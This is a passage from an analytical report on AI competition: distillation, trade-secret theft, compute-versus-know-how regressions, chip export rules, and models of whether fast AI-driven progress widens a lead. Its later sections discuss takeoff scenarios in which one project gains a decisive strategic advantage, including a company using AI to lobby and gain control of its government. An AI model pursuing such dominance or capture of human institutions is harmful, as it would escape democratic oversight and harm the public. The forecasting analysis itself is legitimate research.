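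xAI tested that boundary in court. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI too, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to steal secrets or that the former employees had used any there, but she allowed xAI to amend the complaint and try again. A developer therefore has to show more than that its former employees took files and now work for a rival, and evidence of what happened next is usually inside the rival's offices.

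### Stolen files and stolen models

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer was by Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google. He began copying confidential files in May 2022 and moved thousands of pages to a personal account over the following year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a large model. Meanwhile, he was working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

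Google did not discover the copying until the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after it began. But the documents would not have been enough to build a competitor to Google. As with the atomic bomb, a thief who has the plans still needs the equipment, in this case advanced chips and the factories that make them.

Someone who stole a frontier developer's weights could run the model immediately, without training anything, and could also distil it using its full output probabilities. Weights have leaked before. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta had begun sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Neither was the best model of its time.

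### What a follower keeps when access ends

A student model keeps its abilities after the teacher's owner closes the accounts, and its developer can reuse the saved answers to train later models. But the best models keep improving, so this year's best teacher will soon be mediocre. A company that relies on distillation needs access to each new teacher and can't start until somebody releases one. Epoch AI therefore treats distillation mainly as a way to catch up rather than overtake.

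Wildeford objects in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that distillation also improves a company's starting position for developing its next models, especially as AI takes on more of the research. Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba give this some support. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and to study new model designs, and that work would remain useful after Anthropic closed every account. A student model can also overtake its teacher if its developer adds other improvements. Lambert believes that Anthropic once made Claude Sonnet better than its larger model, Opus, partly by distilling Opus.

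A leader can protect itself from distillation by keeping its best model private. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted customers could use. So distillation can shrink a lead in released models but barely affect a lead in internal ones. Hiring and theft can shrink both leads, since employees work with models and methods that customers have never seen.

Hiring probably passes on more lasting knowledge than theft or copying through model outputs. Stolen documents and weights show a developer's work at one moment, and they become outdated as the developer moves on. A researcher's knowledge of their old employer becomes outdated too, but good judgement about experiments also applies to future models.

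The defences of autumn 2026 should make it easier to tell how much distillation was helping Chinese developers. If it helped a lot, Chinese models built with data gathered after September should lag further behind American ones than earlier models did. But the tighter American chip controls should also widen the gap, so that alone would not show that distillation mattered.

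## Statistical estimates of what computing power and private know-how contribute

A follower that loses access to a rival's outputs has to make up for it with compute or better methods of its own. Researchers can estimate how much each contributes by comparing many models that differ in size, age and developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" here means whatever lets one developer consistently get more out of the same compute than others do.

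### A regression on 809 models

Most of the models came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, and many were variants of one another, built on 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues added closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimated training compute as six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so for 16 models they relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

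They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, corrected for guessing. Scores change slowly near 0% and 100%, so they converted each one to log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

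Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it represents progress that all developers share. Each of ten major developers has its own developer effect, which is the same for all its models. The remainder is the part of a particular model's score that the other terms don't explain.

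Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The period effect rose by 0.69 between early 2023 and late 2024, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as one in late 2024. The developer effects of Nvidia and Microsoft are worth about 60 times the compute of a typical small developer, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek's. Even among models from a single developer, after allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

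Compute explained 32% of the differences in score across all models, and 45% among those from the major developers. Developer effects explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress between 3% and 10%. Nearly all the rest was residual variation, which is large because developers experiment, specialise their models and sometimes fail.

### The frontier and the small models

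Mertens and colleagues then used the equation to explain two changes. One is the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other is the drop in size of the smallest major-developer model that could score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
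| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute (log-odds) | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date. Among small models, private and shared improvements contributed about equally and together made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. If small developers are included, the cut is nearly 8,000-fold.

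Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company is unlikely to stay at the frontier without superior access to compute. They also conclude that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume, because a meaningful part of efficiency is specific to particular developers.

The first conclusion is about growth over time and doesn't show that compute decides which of two rivals is ahead. They attribute 88% of GPT-4.5's performance to compute, but their coefficients give that percentage only if GPT-4.5 is compared with a model trained with about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used. Compute easily explains why GPT-4.5 beats such a small model. Companies at the frontier differ in compute by perhaps a factor of ten, and efficiency differences that large are common in the data.

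Extra compute also seems to help less among larger models. When the sample contained only the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. In the same sample, the developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI differ by the equivalent of at most a threefold difference in compute, which is within the margin of error. The leaders' private know-how may therefore have helped them about equally, at least until early 2025.

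### Problems with the compute figures

The compute estimates for the largest models are uncertain. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, a later model. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is too high, compute at the frontier grew by much less than 5,000-fold.

To check that their result didn't depend on such guesses, they repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's figures. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model, and compute was still the largest contributor. But they put V3 at 10<sup>25.8</sup> FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which includes the training of V3. They seem to have counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for each token. By Epoch AI's estimate, V3 took about five times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At 0.79 for every tenfold increase in compute, that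 accounts for only about 30% of the improvement in score. (Correcting other models of the same design would also change the 0.79.) The check therefore supports their conclusion much less than it appears to, and DeepSeek is probably more efficient than they estimate.

### Efficiency that may not be secret

A high developer effect shows that a company gets good scores from little compute, but its methods may not be secret. Nvidia, for example, has published how it made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the original into what remained. The compute figure for Minitron 4B also leaves out the training of the larger model, which makes Nvidia look more efficient. A developer that tuned its models to this kind of exam would look more efficient too.

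The evidence is weakest for the three companies whose secrets matter most to the race. The estimated effects are equivalent to having about 10 times a small developer's compute for OpenAI, 9 times for Anthropic and 13 times for xAI, but none is statistically significant. Most of the significant effects are for companies with many small open models in the sample.

The equation also gives each developer a single effect for the whole two and a half years. Secrecy might give a company a shorter lead, such as six months of using a method before rivals copy it. Most of the benefit from such a lead would end up in the remainder for the models that used the method.

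Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. The main results therefore leave out the most important new method of the period. Adding these models reduced compute's contribution to progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest. The choice of test made less difference at the frontier. On a test of hard mathematics problems, compute explained 73% of the best model's performance, but shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5 times, and the spread within companies was 186-fold instead of 41-fold.

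### Three ways to make up for a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that invention, replication and distillation probably can't fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. What counts is how much more each of these helps the poorer company than the richer one:

remaining gap = compute gap × leader's gain in efficiency ÷ follower's gain in efficiency

An efficiency gain helps the follower catch up only if it benefits it more than the leader. If a new method halves the compute that both companies need, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. If distillation makes the follower four times as efficient and does nothing for the leader, the gap falls to 2.5-fold.

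Poorer companies have some advantages as inventors. A shortage of compute forces them to economise, and they lose less if a risky training run fails. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and the group comparison it used to train R1. But inventors need compute to test whether an idea works on a large model, and some ideas save proportionally more compute as models grow. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one of them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, and doubts that poorer companies innovate faster.

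Replication helps the leaders too, so Epoch AI doubts that it can offset a tenfold gap. Distillation favors followers more, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Olmo 3, an open model developed partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI probably distilled GPT-5 mini from a larger model, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation can produce several-fold savings, but not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities.

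Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a guess from a few examples. The examples also measure different savings, since Olmo 3 needed less data while GPT-5 mini is cheaper to run. The regression gives some reason to think that a tenfold gap could be overcome. Nvidia's estimated efficiency is about 27 times DeepSeek's, and both are major developers. But the largest advantages appear in small models, and nobody has shown that a company can keep such an advantage when it trains a model ten times as large.

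### Compute and scores in particular models

If compute decides which developer leads, models trained with more compute should score higher on measures of capability. Epoch AI publishes models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index alongside estimates of their training compute, and labels how confident it is in each compute estimate.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in estimate | Score | Range |
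|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Likely | 126.0 | 122–134 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative | 147.4 | 144–154 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Confident | 140.8 | 135–148 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 150.0 | 146–158 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 146.5 | 143–152 |
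| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 148.2 | 145–155 |

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, two days before GPT-5. Because both models come from the same company and period, compute should account for an unusually large part of the difference between them. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute and scored 9 points higher, or roughly 8 points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI may have kept some of its best methods out of a model that anyone could study, in which case the effect of compute is smaller than this estimate.

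By that rule, Grok 4 should have beaten GPT-5 by about 7 points, since xAI used nearly eight times as much compute. Grok 4 came out a month earlier and scored 2.6 points lower. This suggests that methods can outweigh compute even between rich companies, though both compute estimates are speculative and the ranges for the two scores overlap. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which is hard to reconcile with the high efficiency that Mertens and colleagues estimate for xAI's earlier models.

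Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of its compute. But it came out nearly six months later, so Moonshot could use everything others had published since and distil from newer models. K2.5 also scored 7 points higher than gpt-oss-120b with only slightly more compute. About half a year of better methods and data therefore made up for most of a tenfold shortage of compute. A company can follow the leaders this way, but OpenAI and Google had both released better models than GPT-5 by the time K2.5 came out.

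### Meta and xAI

Abundant computing power doesn't guarantee a good model. Meta had plenty of money and chips when its Llama 4 models disappointed users in 2025. According to Epoch AI, its staff then reportedly discussed abandoning the largest of them, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed model.

Meta recovered quickly, though. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's data, 2.6 points below the best model available and only two months behind the frontier. By September the frontier had moved well ahead, while Meta's best score had barely changed. The recovery may have come from Meta's compute or from the researchers it hired, but few poorer companies could have paid for either.

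xAI entered the race faster than anyone. About two years after its founding, its Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, then three months old. A new company can therefore buy its way to the frontier if it spends enough on compute and hires people who know how to use it. Staying there has been harder. In September 2026 xAI was six or seven months behind, even though its owner had computing capacity to spare. A shortage of compute was probably not what held xAI back.

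### Whether small budgets eventually catch up

A poorer company might also catch up by waiting for compute to matter less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, imagined a developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model, while the leaders increase their spending 3.6-fold every year. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as productive. These gains increase the small developer's effective compute 3.9-fold a year, while the leaders' grows 14-fold because they also spend more.

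Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. No model can reduce its loss below a certain floor, because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable part, above the floor, shrinks as compute grows:

avoidable loss = A × compute<sup>−0.155</sup>

Here A is a constant. With these growth rates, the gap between the small developer and the leaders peaks after a little over three years, at 24% of the avoidable loss that both started with. It falls to 10% after ten years, although the leaders are then spending more than 300,000 times as much, and to 1.4% after 20 years. The gap shrinks because the leaders have little avoidable loss left to remove, while the small developer slowly continues to reduce its own.

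The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate, −0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The empirical evidence is also mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But that is the price of using a model, which a rich company may have paid to train. When they compared models of a fixed size, which is closer to a fixed training budget, the gap appeared steady or growing.

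Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson later limited the claim themselves, with two co-authors, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). They proved that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

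Suppose a leader's model makes a mistake in 0.1% of the steps of a task and a follower's in 1%. Their success rates on a single step, 99.9% and 99%, are almost the same. But if one mistake ruins the whole task, the leader's model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps, while the follower's has the same chance on a task of only 69. If both models make a tenth as many mistakes, their success rates per step become almost identical, but the difference between the lengths of task they can finish half the time grows tenfold. A small developer can therefore catch up on short, fixed tasks while falling further behind on long ones.

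Which measure matters depends on the use. Chess programs have improved far beyond what is needed to beat the world champion, and a cheap phone can now do it. A dangerous ability may work the same way if the harm comes once a model crosses a fixed threshold. But if contracts go to whichever model is best, a tiny advantage in score can win every one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so on this measure a developer with a fixed budget would keep falling further behind. In practice, followers' budgets grow too. A follower that always had a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would stay about the same number of points behind. Open and Chinese models have roughly fit this pattern, keeping a steady distance from the leader without catching up.

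Fogelson and colleagues also assume that everyone benefits from better chips and methods. If leaders keep more of their methods private, followers catch up more slowly, but they still catch up on limited measures as long as some progress is shared. This could take decades, and the gap may widen first, so eventual convergence is little help to a company that has to compete in the next few years.

### New limits on renting chips

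By the same logic, restricting a rival's compute only delays its progress on measures with an upper limit, but can keep it behind permanently on the others. In November 2026 the American government extended its export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing rules, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

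According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and some other countries, and exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, unless the recipient is American.

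At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Kimi K2.5. A company that could rent only that many chips could still train a good model, but slowly and with none left for experiments.

Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

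Access to chips had both loosened and tightened during the year. In January BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues export licences, had made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China by agreeing to consider applications it would previously have been expected to refuse. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

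### Two causes at once

The rule arrived within weeks of the new defences against distillation, and reports about individual companies mention both. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. It says that Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, that better protection against distillation was part of the reason for the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Tom's Hardware also cites Reuters but attributes the delay to a shortage of chips. The Reuters text seems more reliable because it is closer to the source and the rule had hardly begun when GLM-5.5 was due.

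Moonshot is exposed to both changes. It rents much of its computing power overseas, and it expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. A source told Reuters that the defences had slowed Moonshot down and that it had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and credits its own changes to the model's design.

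The two causes are hard to separate even in principle, because distillation saves compute. A company that can't collect a rival's answers needs more reinforcement learning of its own, just when chips are harder to rent. Losing access to both could hurt it more than the two separate effects combined. Companies also adapt to the chip shortage. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.4 in late November and claims that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times its size. If that is true, the shortage may have encouraged the kind of invention that Epoch AI thinks poorer companies are good at.

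Comparing DeepSeek with Moonshot might help identify the cause. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so the rental rule should affect it less than Moonshot. If Moonshot falls back and DeepSeek doesn't, compute is the likelier cause. But Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is also struggling with the new defences.

The timing of events allows a slightly better test. Anthropic began tightening its defences at the end of August, while many existing rental arrangements can continue until February. Chinese models released in between should therefore reflect the defences more than the rule. The comparison is still imperfect because some companies acted before they had to. In November, Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

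## Arguments and models on whether faster progress widens a lead

Chip limits and defences against distillation affect followers at today's pace of research. If AI systems take over most of that research, the pace will change for leaders and perhaps for followers too. People have argued since at least 2008 about whether the leader would then widen its lead.

### One project or many

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, collects the posts. In it, Dai and Crowley write that the two also held a live debate in June 2011.

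Yudkowsky expected a single project to outpace the others through recursive self-improvement, which he compared with a nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly less than one more to split on average, but grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. A project that crossed the equivalent threshold a little before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they crossed it. He also doubted that rivals could copy its improvements. Chimpanzees gained nothing from the millions of years of improvement in our ancestors' brains, because one species can't copy another's brain. AIs with very different designs might be just as unable to share improvements.

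Hanson expected AI to develop more like farming or industry did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought various people would improve various technologies over decades or centuries, building on each other's inventions. If most progress comes as small improvements by many people, one project can pull away only by out-inventing everyone else combined, or by using their inventions while hiding its own. Hanson also thought people too readily imagine future systems as self-sufficient, when real economies depend more and more on trade.

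Events since then favour Hanson's view on sharing. The leading developers all build on the same basic network design, and one company's model can learn from another's answers. The same events are much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's feedback loop, because until recently people rather than AI did nearly all the research.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the question into one of timing. He described the speed of an AI's improvement as a fraction:

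speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Once the AI supplies most of that effort itself, optimisation power grows with the AI's ability, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

Bostrom then compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. If the takeoff lasts hours or days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy, and several projects will probably go through it together. Over months or years, either could happen. Today's leading companies are weeks or months apart, so a takeoff lasting a week could leave one company with no close rivals, while all of them would go through one lasting 18 months.

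The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that AI takeoff would be gradual. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is brilliant at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using that one to speed up their research. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expected, since economies now take decades to double. The two resumed the argument in September 2021, in a conversation published as *MIRI conversations: technology forecasting and gradualism*. Christiano expected no huge jumps, and he expected AI to change the world a great deal before it reached human level.

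A gradual takeoff makes it less likely that one company has powerful AI while its rivals have nothing comparable. But gradual progress can still be private, so Christiano's argument doesn't by itself show that a lead would stay small.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In 2019, Kokotajlo assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still put the chance that a single project could dominate the world at 30% or more. He started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several great powers of the past 300 years could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Thirty years of progress would take three years at 10 times the speed and about four months at 100 times.

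Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how one project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Each project can use every public discovery plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private discoveries is ahead, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. He expected leading companies to become secretive early in the takeoff and live off investors' money, and he expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. England had failed to keep its industrial technology to itself, but he thought a company could keep secrets more easily than an entire economy.

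In Kokotajlo's example, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that speed, however, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his own argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 100 private ideas and a follower has 10, the follower needs three years to make up the difference at 30 new ideas a year, but less than four months at 300. So a lead in time shrinks when everyone speeds up, unless the leader's stock of private ideas grows to match.

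If every project keeps all its ideas private, the leader's stock of private ideas grows as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He then supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance would still grow slightly, but the time between them would fall sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

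A reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo accepted that it might. But measuring the lead in ideas doesn't fix his original argument. If dominance requires a lead equal to 30 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, a project that starts with three years' worth needs ten times as many private ideas as it has, and public research won't supply them however fast it goes.

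Kokotajlo still thought a company could dominate if it did a large share of the important research itself, and guessed that 30% of it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of it, for instance by using AI to lobby.

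### An equation for the follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts both kinds of progress into one equation. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Gan had two countries in mind, but the same equation can describe two companies:

follower's speed = a × e<sup>γt</sup> × φ(F<sub>B</sub>) ÷ φ(0) + δ × (F − F<sub>B</sub>)

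F is the leader's capability and F<sub>B</sub> the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows as the follower adds compute (at rate γ) and as better models make research more productive (φ). The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

The dispute is easier to see if all the speeds are constant. Let the leader advance by g points a month and the follower by r points through its own research, and let diffusion close a fraction d of the gap each month. Then

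monthly change in the gap = g − r − d × gap

A wider gap brings the follower more knowledge, so the gap stops changing once diffusion makes up the whole difference between the two companies' research:

gap = (g − r) ÷ d

Suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year, which is close to the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Let r be 0.5 and d be 0.15, both chosen only for illustration. The gap settles at 0.75 ÷ 0.15, or 5 points, which the leader covers in four months. Now suppose that AI triples some of these rates.

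| What becomes three times as fast | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 |
| The leader's research | 22 | 5.8 |
| Both companies' own research | 15 | 4 |
| Both companies' research and diffusion | 5 | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky's lone project is an extreme version of the second row. The third row matches Kokotajlo's two cars, which are farther apart in distance but not in time. In the fourth row, everything the follower does speeds up along with the leader, so the gap in points stays the same and the follower covers it in a third of the time. This is roughly what Hanson expected and what Kokotajlo described when he added wind to the car example.

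Even in the second row, the lead in months grows by less than half. Dividing the gap by g gives (1 − r/g) ÷ d months, which can never exceed 1/d. With d at 0.15, the leader can't get more than 6.7 months ahead, however fast it progresses. Its lead in capability can still become very large, and if dominance depends on capability, 22 points may be enough. The gap also opens gradually, and would be about 15 points six months after the leader alone sped up.

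The upper limit in months exists only because the equation lets the follower absorb any amount of knowledge. In the second row, the follower must absorb 3.25 points every month, which it might not manage if it is short of chips or experienced staff. If it could absorb at most 2 points a month, it would advance by 2.5 while the leader advanced by 3.75, and the gap would grow by 1.25 points a month indefinitely.

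The record doesn't clearly fit any of the rows. Progress on the Epoch index more than doubled in speed in 2024, and the gap between open and closed models has since swung between about 1 and 11 points.

### What Gan's own numbers imply

Gan chose δ to fit two assumptions from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is six months behind and that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. These imply that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because diffusion weakens as the gap closes, leaving the follower increasingly reliant on its own research. At the constant speeds above, a leader that stopped when it was four months ahead would keep its lead for about six months. If it instead slowed to 0.5 points a month, the speed of the follower's own research, it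 would never lose the lead, but the lead would shrink towards zero.

The share of progress that comes from diffusion depends heavily on the assumed lag. If the follower is four months behind and still needs 12 months to catch up, the share is 94% in the constant-speed version. If it is eight months behind, the share is 58%. Nobody has measured the share directly.

Gan also considers a follower that relies on its own research, learning nothing from the leader, and is six months behind with equal research capacity. If the leader stopped, this follower would catch up in 4.4 months, because its growing compute would let it cover the same ground faster than the leader had. A poor company that copies can therefore be much less of a threat to a leader that slows or stops than a rich company that does its own research, even if both are the same number of months behind.

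Gan's model also shows how a lead can become less secure while the gap in capability stays constant. If both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding compute, a follower that secretly resumed could catch up in 12 months at first, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two, because the added compute lets each month of research achieve more.

In the model, secrecy that halves diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. These cuts aren't equally hard to achieve, and Gan doesn't estimate what any of them would cost.

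Gan's full model can't settle whether faster progress widens a lead, because it assumes diffusion stays the same, which is disputed. In the model, research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff for both countries while δ stays fixed, similar to the third row of the table.

### Whether copying speeds up too

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would nearly stop once AIs do the research, because no human staff would need to know the secrets. A rival would have nobody to hire or bribe, and no human spy could join a team of AIs in a data centre. The commenter also expects the company with better AI to be much harder to hack.

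Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who wrote the essay under discussion, replied that spies and hackers probably account for only a small part of diffusion, and that companies reveal more by selling products and announcing results, as OpenAI did with o1. He also saw no reason why copying would speed up less than inventing, since AI can help copiers follow the clues they start with.

The two came closer to agreement once they noticed they were imagining different followers. If the follower has AI nearly as good as the leader's, its copying should speed up almost as much as the leader's inventing. If it depends on human engineers, it will still need months to take a product apart, and the product will be obsolete by the time it succeeds. Diffusion may therefore speed up only for close followers, so a small gap at the start of a takeoff might stay small while a large one grew. The claims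 in the second and fourth rows of the table could then both be true, but of different companies.

Some delays won't shrink much for anyone. If the frontier moved at 45 points a year, the three months that Epoch AI allows for a new training run would be enough to leave a follower about 11 points behind. The last row can hold only if training runs also get shorter.

### Using the leader's own model

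A follower without good AI of its own might rent the leader's. Suppose a company uses its sixth model to build its seventh and the seventh to build its eighth, and then sells access to the eighth. A rival could use the eighth to build a ninth without having paid to develop the seventh or eighth. Self-improving AI would then help the rival as much as the company that developed it.

The usual reply is that leaders will keep their best models in house. They could sell weaker general models, strong but specialized models, or only their AI's output. They could also ration access, since a rival would need to run very many AI researchers at once to benefit much. If the frontier advanced 45 points a year and a company held each model back for four months, its internal model would be 15 points better than the one its rivals could rent. Its researchers would also have used the better model during those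 four months.

Keeping models private costs money. Kokotajlo thought a company could run on investors' money for about five years, and pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit. Costs are much larger now. Sales help cover them, and a company that withheld its best models might lose customers to a competitor that didn't. A follower can also get access to a good model if just one leading company sells one or has its weights stolen. A company whose second-best model still beats everyone else's best can withhold its best at little cost, but companies that are nearly level will find this much harder.

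Renting a model also gives the rival only part of what it needs. An AI researcher needs compute to test its ideas. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would get excellent advice about experiments it didn't have the compute to run. So the objection is strong against the claim that a lead in methods grows by itself, but much weaker when the leader also has more compute.

### RAND's feedback loops

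A leader could also pull away through sales and investment, without any AI improving itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models two rival economies, though the number of customers and the amount of hardware matter to companies in much the same way. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that the economy itself keeps enlarging until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. The term refers to the ability to dominate, whether or not the leader wants to.

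The model follows the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their technology and in how widely they use AI. While hardware is plentiful and any initial head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in quality gap = λ<sub>x</sub> × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ<sub>z</sub> × use gap

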